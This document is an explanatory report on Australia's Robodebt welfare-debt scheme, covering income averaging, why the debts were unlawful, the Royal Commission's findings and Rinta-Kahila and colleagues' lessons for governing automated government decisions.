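# Tapani Rinta-Kahila's lessons from Robodebt for governing automated and AI-based government decisions

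## How Robodebt worked and why its debts were unlawful

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that raised debts against current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. It ran through Centrelink, the welfare payment service, then part of the Department of Human Services, which later became Services Australia. The scheme used a method called income averaging, in which a computer system took a person's income for a longer period, often a whole year, from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights of that period and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one. Where the averaged figure implied a lower benefit than the person had received, the department claimed to have overpaid them and sought to recover the money. The government gave up defending the method in a test case in November 2019, and in 2020 it began cancelling and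 refunding debts based on it.

Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher at the University of Queensland Business School, studied Robodebt with his colleagues Ida Asadi Someh, Nicole Gillespie and Marta Indulska, and with Shirley Gregor of the Australian National University. They concluded, in the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*, that organisational and technical failures together caused its collapse. They use the term "algorithmic decision-making", but the more common term is automated decision-making (ADM), which means using a computer system to make all or part of a decision that an official used to make. Some ADM systems use AI, but Robodebt applied fixed rules without any machine learning, and the rule that caused most of the harm was a simple division.

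### From tax record to debt

Centrelink sets Australian income support payments each fortnight based on what recipients report earning in the past two weeks, so a person can be entitled to a payment in one fortnight and to nothing in the next. The tax office, by contrast, holds records of what each employer reported paying over a financial year, which runs from 1 July to 30 June.

*Debt by design*, by the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford (2021), traces the practice of comparing the two sets of records to 1991. Robodebt changed what officials did with a mismatch. The older practice is described in the overview of the report by the Royal Commission, the highest form of public inquiry in Australia, which is reproduced in the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Each year officers reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood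 of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. They could raise a debt only after these steps. This process had human oversight, meaning checks by an official who has the information, time and authority to change or stop a decision.

Robodebt kept the data matching but removed most of the checking. The 2015 plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the department meant to handle most of them online with as little staff time as possible.

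When the system flagged a discrepancy, it automatically sent the person a letter. Murphy (2021), the Federal Court judge who approved the first class-action settlement, described the letter in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. It said that the tax office's information differed from Centrelink's records, and that the person had to confirm or update their income by a certain date. Otherwise, the department would rely on the tax data, and a debt might result.

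To explain a discrepancy, people needed payslips or bank statements, sometimes for work from five years earlier. The department's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. Officials had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the online portal. Many former recipients never saw a letter, because it went to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact.

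If someone did not reply, or sent too little information, the system averaged the tax-office income. It did the same for people who logged on and confirmed the figure. Many did so in good faith, because the amount was correct for the year and nobody had warned them that the department would spread it over every fortnight. Averaging was therefore the normal outcome. By 27 January 2017, according to the departmental figures in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, 99,404 in all.

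Centrelink then recovered the debts by deducting money from current recipients' benefits and requiring former recipients to enter a repayment arrangement. The department could also take tax refunds, recover money from bank accounts, use private debt collectors and add a 10 per cent penalty. The debt notice mentioned merits review, in which a tribunal reconsiders a government decision and can replace it with a better one, but it did not explain how the sum had been calculated. This weakened contestability, the practical ability to understand a decision, challenge it and have it corrected, because a right of review is of little use to people who cannot see what there is to dispute.

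### A worked example

Suppose a person earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and claims no benefit. The job then ends, and for the remaining 13 fortnights the person has no income, reports none, and receives a benefit. Suppose also that the first $100 of income in a fortnight does not affect the benefit, and every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. The real rules were more complicated and varied by payment.

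The year's income is $26,000. Divided by 26, it comes to $1,000 a fortnight.

| Fortnights | Actual income | Averaged income | Overpayment calculated per fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 13 (working, no benefit) | $2,000 | $1,000 | none |
| 14 to 26 (on benefit) | $0 | $1,000 | $450 |

The $450 is half of the $900 above the free area. Over 13 fortnights it adds up to $5,850, provided the benefit was at least $450 a fortnight to begin with. The true debt is zero. With the 10 per cent penalty, the demand would reach $6,435.

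If the employer had reported the dates of the job, the system could have spread the $26,000 over the 13 fortnights of work, arrived at the correct $2,000 a fortnight, and counted no income in the benefit period. But employers only had to specify the financial year, so the system assigned many people's income to months when they had earned nothing.

Averaging is accurate for steady earners. If someone earned $1,000 every fortnight of the year but reported only $400, averaging would correctly find that they were overpaid by $300 a fortnight under the same simplified rule. But welfare recipients are less likely than most people to have steady earnings. Whiteford cites official statistics showing that in 2018 pay varied from one pay period to the next for about a quarter of all Australian employees and 51 per cent of casual workers. People also move on and off benefits within a year as they lose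 and find jobs. Averaging works poorly for students too because, as Whiteford later pointed out in Austaxpolicy, the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Income tests since the 1980s had encouraged recipients to take part-time work, which is often irregular, so the scheme was hardest on people who had responded to that encouragement.

Of the reviews that ended in a debt between 2016 and 2019, nearly 60 per cent concerned people under 35, who made up just under 39 per cent of payment recipients. About half concerned people who no longer received any payment.

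### Why the debts had no legal basis

Under the Social Security Act 1991, entitlement depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people would get help in the weeks when they had little or nothing. An annual total divided by 26 does not prove what someone earned in a given fortnight unless other evidence shows that their earnings were constant. In the test case of Deanna Amato, the Federal Court explained that nothing before the decision-maker showed that the average matched her real income. The conclusion that she owed a debt was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", in the words of a press report preserved in the AI Incident Database.

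Murphy declared in 2021 that a debt decision was invalid if four conditions all held: the benefit depended on fortnightly income, the government assumed a higher income than the person had reported, the assumption came from averaging tax-office data over a longer period, and no other evidence supported it, such as evidence of a constant wage. The court ruled out averaging as the only proof, but did not outlaw averaging itself or data-matching.

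The scheme also reversed the onus of proof, the duty to prove a disputed fact. As Whiteford notes, the Act required the government to prove that a debt existed, but Robodebt in effect required the individual to prove that it did not. This made the lack of evidence worse, because the department treated an unanswered letter as grounds for applying the average, even though a missing reply gives no information about income and may only mean that the person has moved house. The letters also had a doubtful legal basis, because they told people "You need to tell us" but the department had not issued them under any of its statutory powers to demand information. The penalty had even less basis, because it presupposed that a person had broken the law by failing to report a change of income, and the department's only evidence of that was the same average.

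A person may still have owed money even if the debt decision was invalid. In the class action, the Commonwealth (the national government) argued that some people really had been overpaid, even though it had calculated their debts on an invalid basis. The judge, Murphy, also thought the claims were weak for people who had answered the letter with payslips that Centrelink then used to calculate their debts, because starting the process with a Robodebt letter probably did not invalidate a debt based on real evidence.

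### From the 2015 pilot to the 2026 payments law

The scheme began as a pilot in early 2015, according to Services Australia. The government included it in a May 2015 Budget package that it said would save $1.7 billion over five years. Staff first ran a manual version. The online system, the Online Compliance Intervention, had a limited release in July 2016 and a full release in September, when the volume rose from around 1,000 people in the last part of the trial to 20,000 letters a week.

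By December, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reported in April 2017, and a Senate committee followed in June. The department rewrote its letters, improved the portal and renamed the programme twice, but it kept both averaging and the reversed onus of proof. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaged tax data as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The government neither followed these decisions nor appealed against them. An appeal would have brought the question before a court two years earlier.

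That took individual lawsuits. In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid challenged a debt of more than $3,700 against a former student named Masterton. Within a week Centrelink cut it to around $600, and soon afterwards it accepted that there was no debt, so the court had nothing to decide. Amato's case lasted longer. She had studied in 2012 and, as Carney (2019) recounts, Centrelink had sent its letters to an old address; she learned of the debt when the government took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. Published accounts put the debt at between $2,754 and just over $3,200. After she sued, Centrelink asked her employers for her pay records, as its officers would have done before 2015, and the debt fell to $1.48. It then dropped the claim but refused to pay interest, so the case went on. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court made orders that the debt was invalid. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope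 everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) notes that both sides had agreed to them. Eight days before the orders, an internal email had told Centrelink staff to stop relying on averaging alone.

A class action began the same month. In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected on averaged debts and to reduce the unpaid ones to zero, and in June 2021 Murphy approved a settlement that added $112 million, including legal costs. No court ever ruled on the scheme's legality in a fully contested case, because the government had conceded in Amato and the parties to the class action settled on the first day of the trial. But the government's own admissions leave little doubt that the scheme was unlawful.

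Published totals for the scheme differ because they count different things. The court counted about 433,000 people against whom the government unlawfully asserted debts based on averaging. Those debts were worth at least $1.763 billion, and the government collected about $751 million from 381,000 of those people. The class action had about 648,000 members because it also included people whose debts were based on their own payslips. The Royal Commission counted about 526,000 people and 794,000 debts. The 526,000 were people who received debt notices under the scheme, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, and one person could have several debts. The Commission's figures are the best measure of the scheme's overall reach.

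Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) on 7 July 2023, with 57 recommendations. Her inquiry also made public thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class sought to appeal the 2021 settlement. They argued that the documents supported a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires an official to have known, or been recklessly indifferent to the risk, that an act was unlawful and would cause harm. The government settled again by a deed of September 2025, and Beach (2026) approved the terms on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The new settlement provides up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation, on top of the earlier $112 million. Most eligible people can choose between a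 fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses. Beach considered the misfeasance case strong for the period from 2017 onwards, but the settlement means that no court will try it.

Parliament then passed a law to protect the payments, the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill, named after one of the two appellants. It received royal assent on 18 September 2026 (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The law excludes the compensation from the income tests for social security and veterans' benefits, so Centrelink cannot cut a person's benefit because of a Robodebt payout. Separate legislation is to exempt the compensation from income tax. About 125,000 people are to share the money, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. As of October 2026, the fixed payments were expected to end in March 2027 and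 the individually assessed ones to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

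## What Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors conclude

Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors wanted to know why a welfare department launched such a harmful scheme and kept it running long after people had pointed out the fault. Earlier research had warned that ADM could cause widespread discrimination, but few researchers had studied the damage caused by a real government system. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and System Destructiveness*, Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues (2021) used Robodebt to build a model of how a socially destructive programme starts, what sustains it and how it loses its legitimacy. The study appeared in print in the *European Journal of Information Systems* in 2022 and won a medal for the journal's best paper.

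The model draws on systems thinking, which concerns how the parts of an organisation affect one another, and on the theory of organisational limits, which concerns what constrains an organisation and its staff. For example, according to the University of Queensland article on the study, the design of a computer system limits what it can do, management policy limits what workers can do, and cultural and political biases limit how rationally managers decide. Robodebt had all of these problems: the software could not handle irregular work, staff had instructions not to look into cases themselves, and managers discounted the warnings they received.

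Two years later the same authors wrote a teaching case for business students, *Managing unintended consequences of algorithmic decision-making* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2023). It describes Centrelink as a sociotechnical system, meaning one whose people, tasks, structures and technology affect one another. An agency that hands decisions to software therefore has to rethink its staff's work and its dealings with the public at the same time.

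### Three restrictions on human agency

The study found that the system restricted human agency, meaning people's ability to judge and act for themselves. It did so through minimal human oversight, a reversed onus of proof and forced self-service, according to the Australian National University's *Robo dont misuse algorithmic decision making systems*.

Before Robodebt, caseworkers treated the computer's matches as "raw data" that still needed checking, as Rinta-Kahila put it in the University of Queensland article. The department then stopped requiring officers to confirm with employers when a person had earned the income, according to *Data matching*, a chapter of the Australian Senate committee's 2017 report. After that, letters went out without any official checking them. Small discrepancies, such as an employer's name that differed between the two databases, also went unnoticed, although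 an officer could have cleared up many of them in a minute.

The checking still had to be done, and the department left it to the recipients. The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) reported the Ombudsman's finding that the project had moved complex fact-finding and data entry to individuals, so the project's success depended on how easily people could use the system. But recipients were in a weaker position than the officials they replaced, because the department could require an employer to hand over pay records, while a former employee could only ask for them.

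Forced self-service made people do this work through an online portal that many found confusing. Staff had instructions to direct people to the portal instead of looking into their cases. Even those who got through to someone might get no help. Melanie Klieve, a spa supervisor, received a notice in 2016 for about $2,500, and Centrelink cut her payments to recover it. When she rang to say she could not live on what was left, she was told nothing could be done, she recalled in Context's *Australian Robodebt scandal shows the risk of rule by algorithm*. She sold her car and relied on charity vouchers for food and petrol.

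Each restriction removed a way to make up for the other two. An unchecked letter does limited harm if the recipient can call an officer who will open the file. People who have to disprove a debt also cope better if they know how the agency arrived at it. But the early letters mentioned neither the averaging nor the helpline number, and staff who took calls had to send people back to the portal. According to the teaching case, even Centrelink employees could not always explain how the system had calculated a debt.

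Moynihan points out in *Robodebt* that the department took people's silence as confirmation that the algorithm was right. The harder it was to respond, the more accurate the calculations appeared. Many people paid because they were frightened, and Rinta-Kahila compared the collection process to extortion.

The design did not save as much work as the department had hoped. People who could not use the portal rang Centrelink or went to its offices, which were not ready for them. The public sector union reported that many staff left because of stress, and Centrelink began offering training in handling aggressive customers. One customer service officer told the union about first hearing of the scheme on television, when complaints were already coming in.

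### Why the warnings did not stop it

Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors trace the scheme's beginnings to the governing party's campaign promise to balance the budget, partly by cracking down on welfare fraud. By one estimate, more than 860,000 recipients owed an average of $1,400 each, but that estimate was based on discrepancies in the records, which may not be debts. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, then the new social services minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", according to the Royal Commission's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

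Decision-makers who saw recipients as likely cheats had little reason to doubt a system that found a lot of cheating. Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors call this tunnel vision. The project's risk management plan listed only the risk of having too few resources and omitted possible harm to citizens, services and the department's reputation. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had warned that aggressive automated debt recovery could cause significant hardship, and Centrelink's own staff had also raised concerns.

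Savings targets had a similar effect. In Australia, one department makes welfare policy and another agency delivers the payments, and each has to find its own savings every year. The Australian National University's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt* explains that an agency that only delivers services can find savings only by becoming more efficient or by enforcing the rules more strictly. Robodebt promised both greater efficiency and stricter enforcement.

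Few outsiders could object while the department was designing the system. According to the teaching case, the department largely excluded groups including the tax office, legal experts, the public sector unions and the government's Digital Transformation Agency, which said it had been "locked out". Tax officials could have explained what their annual records did not show.

Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors argue that once the scheme was running, the government was locked in by money, politics and path dependency, the tendency of earlier choices to make it harder to change course. In January 2017, while newspapers were full of reports of wrong debts, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, insisted that "the system is working". By the end of 2018 the department reported having collected about $865 million. Admitting that averaging was wrong would have cast doubt on every debt already raised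 that way. Critics also faced consequences. Terry Carney, a law professor who had ruled against the debts as a tribunal member, lost that position in September 2017. After a blogger criticised her debt in public, Centrelink passed her personal information to another writer.

The government did respond to some criticism. In *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, said better planning, testing and risk management could have reduced many of the problems. The department agreed to all eight of his recommendations, which concerned usability, transparency and fairness, and released two revised versions of the system between April 2017 and October 2018. It used new letters to disclose the averaging and warn people that they could end up with a debt if they did not get in touch. It also added explanations and alerts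 to the portal, hired temporary helpline staff and consulted welfare organisations. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress".

But the revised versions still averaged income, and recipients still had to disprove the result. One reason is that the Ombudsman had not treated the calculation as the main problem. He thought the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt", according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). This was true if people entered what they had earned each fortnight, so it seemed sensible to help more of them do that. This did not help people who had lost their payslips or never saw the letter. The Ombudsman also took no position on whether the department could lawfully shift the onus of proof. The Senate committee considered this shift a critical problem and called for the scheme to be suspended until the government had resolved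 it.

About 81 per cent of the scheme's reviews took place under its revised versions. The department counted 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 under the second version from early 2017 and 247,459 under the third from October 2018, according to the Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Clearer letters probably helped some people reviewed under the later versions to defend themselves, but they also made the system look repaired when its central rule was still unlawful.

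It took outside pressure to strip the scheme of its legitimacy. The online movement #NotMyDebt publicised the scheme's flaws and helped people challenge their debts. The government gave way only when the 2019 lawsuits forced it to defend the legal basis of averaging in court.

### How automation spreads a faulty rule

The Australian Academy of the Humanities points out that officials dividing annual incomes by 26 could have made the same miscalculations as Robodebt, but more slowly, and people might have found it easier to argue with the officials. A caseworker who averages a student's income might notice from the file that the student only worked over the summer. A program applies the rule to every file in the same way, so everyone with a similar pattern of work gets a similar false debt.

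The errors were corrected more slowly than they were made. Carney, quoted in the teaching case, wrote that when the tribunal overturned a debt, Centrelink accepted the ruling for that person but did not apply it to anyone else. The rule therefore stayed in the program and produced more debts.

Accounts of Robodebt often compare 20,000 cases a year before automation with 20,000 a week afterwards to show its scale. Crikey's *What is robodebt?* calls both figures "interventions". The first is the number of files officers reviewed by hand, and the second is the number of letters the system sent asking people to explain a discrepancy. Neither is a count of debts, because some people who received a letter owed nothing.

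On these figures the pace rose 52-fold, but the scheme did not average 20,000 reviews a week over its life. The department's three totals add up to about 1.15 million reviews. Spread over July 2016 to November 2019, that is roughly 340,000 a year, or about 17 times the manual figure, which is a fairer measure of the increase.

Officers had previously reviewed only the most suspicious files. To reach hundreds of thousands of people, the department also had to include weaker cases, in which an innocent explanation was more likely, and it stopped checking cases at the same time.

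### What the authors recommend

The abstract of the 2021 study stresses that ADM needs "robust governance infrastructures". The university articles and interviews give more specific advice. The teaching case leaves the recommendations to students, whose final task is to write ones that would have prevented the harm.

Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors say that agencies should test an algorithm's accuracy and robustness before release and periodically afterwards. The department ran pilots in 2015, but according to the teaching case, nobody tested whether the system would overestimate debts. A pilot can show how many people answer a letter without showing whether the debts are correct. Comparing the system's results with the payslips of a few hundred casual workers would have revealed the fault.

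They also tell managers to watch for negative feedback and to consider the setting in which they use a system. In Robodebt, the feedback included complaints, staff warnings and lost tribunal cases. A manager who treats each as a separate dispute will miss what they have in common.

Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors also explicitly recommend using technology to support expert staff instead of disempowering them, and training those staff in technical skills and in the fairness and ethics of algorithms. Later research is consistent with this advice. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Public Services* (2026) examined two public-sector cases in which automation eroded service workers' competence and many citizens had bad experiences as a result. An agency whose staff lose their competence in this way may have nobody left who can recognise a wrong decision.

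Rinta-Kahila wants people to keep the power to intervene. In an interview with Context while the Royal Commission was sitting, he said that no algorithm, however sophisticated, could address human issues as sensitive as welfare, but that he was "not against using AI algorithms" to improve these services, provided there was human supervision and intervention. These remarks are consistent if software may match records and do calculations while an official remains responsible for the decision. As an example, Gregor told the Australian National University that an algorithmic system used in child protection in New Zealand had led to better outcomes on balance, and that staff could override it case by case.

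Gregor also called for a thorough risk analysis whenever an organisation uses information technology to make decisions. She said an agency that encourages people to use an online portal should first test it with users.

Two further recommendations follow from the authors' diagnosis. Agencies should consult outside specialists while the design can still be changed, since the authors criticise the department for excluding the tax office, lawyers and other experts. Agencies should also explain each decision well enough for the person to check it, because the Robodebt letters and portal concealed how the system worked. This would have meant showing the income assumed for each fortnight, so that a student could see earnings listed for months without work.

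The last is that the agency should keep the burden of proving a debt. Australian law already required this, but it also has a practical advantage. Evidence will always be missing in some cases, and the side with the burden of proof then loses. If that side is the agency and a letter goes unanswered, it has to either make further enquiries or not claim a debt.

### What one case can show

Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors studied Robodebt, a single, extreme case, largely after the fact. Such a study can show in detail how a failure happened, but not how often automated systems fail. It also can't easily separate the causes, because averaging, the removal of checks and the pressure for savings all came together, and there was no similar scheme without one of them for comparison. Warnings tend to look clearer, too, to people who already know the outcome.

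The teaching case relies on the Ombudsman's and the Senate's reports, press coverage, and submissions by the staff union, Victoria Legal Aid and #NotMyDebt. The submissions are a good source on what went wrong for people and why, but they cannot show how common each problem was, because people who had no trouble with a letter had little reason to make a submission.

In April 2026 Rinta-Kahila became an associate professor at the Hanken School of Economics in Finland, where he leads a four-year project on eight government AI systems from Europe and Australia, according to Günsberg's *New research project explores how government AI can go wrong*. Comparing these cases should help separate the causes specific to Robodebt from those that recur elsewhere. To estimate how often such systems fail, though, researchers would also need to study the ones that work.

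## How the Royal Commission's findings compare

Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors had only public records to work from. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which the government established in August 2022, could order people to give information and hand over documents. It issued 380 notices requiring them to do so, and the Commonwealth produced more than 958,000 documents in response. Commissioner Holmes also heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours.

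According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, direct evidence was so scarce that Holmes had to reconstruct much of what happened from emails and briefs. These records had gaps because officials took no minutes at some of the early meetings. The current and former Information Commissioners, whose office oversees privacy law, also declined to give evidence.

### What happened to the legal advice

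Outsiders could see that Centrelink kept losing tribunal cases and never appealed, but not that government lawyers had advised against the method before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out the sequence of events, which involved two departments. Human Services ran Centrelink and devised the scheme, and Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy.

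In 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The officials at Human Services who had proposed the scheme were not lawyers, and they misread a section of the Social Security Act that allows averaging only in specific circumstances. In January 2015 Social Services told them the plan would need a change in the law. Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from its draft brief to the minister, Scott Morrison.

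The version Morrison signed in February 2015 still told him that the law would have to change. But the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging, and it assured ministers that overpayments would be calculated in the same way as before. The Commission found that this was likely to mislead Cabinet. It concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, although she called it an oversight. It also found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had apparently changed.

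Human Services had no legal advice of its own on the scheme until January 2017, when its acting head asked for some during the public outcry. The Commission found that Campbell had the work stopped because she was worried the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. At Social Services, an official pressured one of the lawyers behind the 2014 advice, who then wrote a new opinion that wrongly accepted averaging as a last resort.

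Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman. It then sent both opinions with a false explanation that Human Services had changed its process in response to the earlier one. The head of Social Services also assured the Ombudsman in writing that the scheme met legal requirements, without having checked. This helps explain why the Ombudsman's 2017 report concentrated on usability. But the Commission also blamed the Ombudsman's office for not seeking its own legal advice when it had two conflicting opinions.

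The same thing happened twice more. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice that questioned the scheme. The department paid the bill but never had the advice finalised, and the scheme ran for another year. In March 2019 the new head of Human Services, Renée Leon, persuaded the Ombudsman to drop a section on legality from his follow-up report, the one that credited the department with significant progress, by telling him the legal position was "not uncertain". The Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on such questions, delivered an opinion on 24 September 2019, but the responsible minister did not learn of it until 29 October.

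The Commission found that Mark Withnell, one of the officials who worked on the wording of the Cabinet proposal, had deliberately misled Cabinet, but it could not conclude that two others who worked on it had meant to do so. It found no bad faith in Leon's delay in passing on the Solicitor-General's opinion. It put its recommendations to refer individuals for civil or criminal prosecution in a sealed chapter.

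### What the Commission concluded about automation

The Commission's chapter on automation describes Robodebt as a set of coded rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action" (quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The system would keep applying those rules until somebody changed them. The Commission concluded that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did".

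A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That goes further than the recommendations, which do not require a person to make or approve automated decisions. Allens Hub (2023), a technology law centre at the University of New South Wales, made a clearer case for such a requirement in its submission to the inquiry. It argued that automation suits prescriptive rules, but that most government decisions need some discretion to be fair, and that in some cases the best arrangement is partial automation with a person making the final decision.

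The Commission was more specific about the need for human judgement when it discussed vulnerable people. Human Services put markers on the files of people who might need extra help, but it decided that some markers, such as those for released prisoners and people with heavy caring responsibilities, were irrelevant to debt reviews. For at least part of the scheme, it offered a review with staff help only to people whose marker was current. In one case, the department had known since 2015 that a man had depression and had reported suicidal thoughts, but it had not put a marker on his file. He later died by suicide. The Commission recommended that markers no longer expire automatically and that staff speak to a person before removing theirs.

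It also criticised the law on automation. Parliament had amended many separate Acts to permit automated decisions, without setting standards for which decisions agencies should automate or how people could have them reviewed. Recommendation 17.1 therefore asks the Commonwealth to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Where agencies automate decisions, the recommendation calls for:

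- a clear path for affected people to seek review
- information on departmental websites that automation is in use, with a plain-language explanation of how it works
- access to the business rules and algorithms, so that independent experts can examine them.

Business rules are the instructions a system follows, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing annual income by 26. An outside expert could have seen the flaw in that rule without testing the software. But disclosure alone would not have stopped the scheme. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks set out the legal objections at a conference, and Campbell had a summary by that evening. The Commission found that she showed little interest in the objections.

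The Commission called Robodebt a "massive systemic failure" on which individual rights of review "could make no impression". In Recommendation 17.2, it therefore asks the government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decision-making. The body would examine the systems' technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use. The recommendation does not mention whether the systems are lawful, although unlawfulness was Robodebt's central problem. An auditor might still consider lawfulness when assessing fairness.

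### Recommendations beyond the automation chapter

Many of the Commission's other recommendations address problems that Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors also identified. They criticised forced self-service, and the Commission recommended that Services Australia design its processes around recipients and let people deal with the agency online, by telephone or in person. The Commission also said staff should explain those processes in plain language and take account of people who move often, live remotely or have trouble using technology.

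The Commission also wanted the agency to consult frontline staff while designing new programmes, and to consult the main advocacy organisations before changing the social security system. It said managers should have a process for responding to what staff tell them. The experience of Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, shows why such a process is needed. She raised her concerns with her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016, and also with her director and assistant director. In January 2017 she emailed Campbell directly, and the Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with what she said.

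The Commission recommended that budget proposals state whether a plan needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. They should also state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law practice, has reviewed the advice and agrees with it. If this rule had applied in 2015, Cabinet would have received the 2014 advice along with the proposal that contradicted it.

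The Commission also recommended publishing significant first-level tribunal decisions and giving both departments a system for bringing them to the attention of senior officials. On 8 March 2017, for example, Terry Carney, then a tribunal member, ordered Human Services to recalculate a debt from fortnightly pay records, which the department had the power to obtain. A departmental lawyer found no grounds for appeal. But the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions like this one, so other recipients, and even other tribunal members, were unlikely to know about them.

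### The two sets of lessons side by side

Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors published their study in 2021, before the Commission existed. The study and the Commission examined the same failure, so the overlap in their conclusions is not evidence that one influenced the other.

| Issue | Rinta-Kahila and co-authors | Royal Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Savings targets, tunnel vision and lock-in, together with a badly designed system | Pressure for savings, a culture that discouraged bad news, and dishonesty about the law |
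| Human oversight | Software should support skilled staff who can intervene | Removing people was a key factor in the harm, but no general rule that a person must decide |
| Contestability | The agency must prove the debt | A clear path to review, and no debt recovery during a dispute unless the law expressly allows it |
| Transparency | Explain each decision well enough for the person to check it | Plain-language notice, and rules and algorithms open to independent experts |
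| Testing and consultation | Test accuracy before release and periodically afterwards; consult outside specialists | Test programmes for their effect on recipients; consult frontline staff and advocacy bodies |
| Legality | Bring in legal experts during design | Attach legal advice to budget proposals and finalise draft advice |
| Outside audit | A general call for robust governance | A body to audit automated decisions, and stronger powers for the Ombudsman |

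The Commission and the authors agree most closely on consultation and on explaining decisions. The Commission's documents also support the authors' account of lock-in, which the authors had to infer from public behaviour. The Commission found that, with managers focused on savings targets, it was "never an option to stop". Tudge, the minister who had defended the system in 2017, believed that a Cabinet decision bound him to continue.

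The authors do more to explain how this happens. Their idea of path dependency fits the conduct of the chief lawyer at Human Services. In 2017 she had told the office that coordinates government legal work that the scheme raised no significant legal issue. When Leon asked in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful, an honest answer would have raised the question of why she had not given it a year earlier. She told Leon that the department's position was strong, which made her assurances even harder to withdraw.

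Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors also put more weight than the Commission on repeated testing and on staff who understand algorithms. The Commission's training recommendations mostly concern legal duties, public administration and service to recipients. Its evidence also suggests that testing is of little use if the people who order it can ignore the result. Contrary to what the teaching case suggests, Human Services had some warning that averaging gave wrong results. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones, and just over 95 per cent of them differed. This was a comparison of methods, not a trial of the finished software, but it had already exposed the fault.

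The authors described managers who discounted warnings, and much of their advice would help managers who want to know when something is wrong. The Commission found that some senior officials had understood the warning and hidden it, which is the main reason its recommendations go further on law and enforcement. It recommended a legal duty on department heads and staff to assist the Ombudsman, and a power to make findings of misconduct against former agency heads. It also recommended standards for recording important decisions, because officials had left no proper record of several decisions that kept critical advice from reaching anyone.

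### Was technology the cause?

Paul Henman, a professor of digital sociology and social policy at the University of Queensland, argued in 2025 that Robodebt "was not a techno-failure" but a failure of political and public-service culture. The Commission's chronology provides strong evidence for this view. Staff ran a manual version of the scheme from July 2015, a year before the online system, and the manual version had already greatly increased the use of averaging. By contrast, a University of Queensland article on the study by Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors describes Robodebt as relying solely on data matching to issue debt notices.

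In 2017 Tudge had a manual step added before the system calculated a debt by averaging, but the department still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of debt calculations over the following three financial years. The online process worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. As a result, much of the later scheme depended on human labour.

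The software also did what officials had designed it to do. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina blamed people's judgement about what the machine could do rather than the machine itself. On this view, a government that wants savings enough to ignore its lawyers will find a way to pursue them with or without a computer. The Commission found that the 2015 Budget included the scheme because of its projected savings, although the people designing it did not think it was ready. The government budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22, but the Commission put the actual savings at about $406 million and the costs at about $971 million, a net loss of $565 million.

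The sociotechnical reply is that automation removed the checks through which staff might have resisted this culture. Before 2015, even an officer who suspected every recipient of cheating had to obtain evidence of a recipient's pay before raising a debt, and that evidence would often have cleared the recipient. No department could have afforded to carry out this check on more than 860,000 possible overpayments, and the promise of an online system made it seem unnecessary. The Australian Academy of the Humanities adds that officials can use an automated system as an "alibi" by citing its output as the reason a person owes money.

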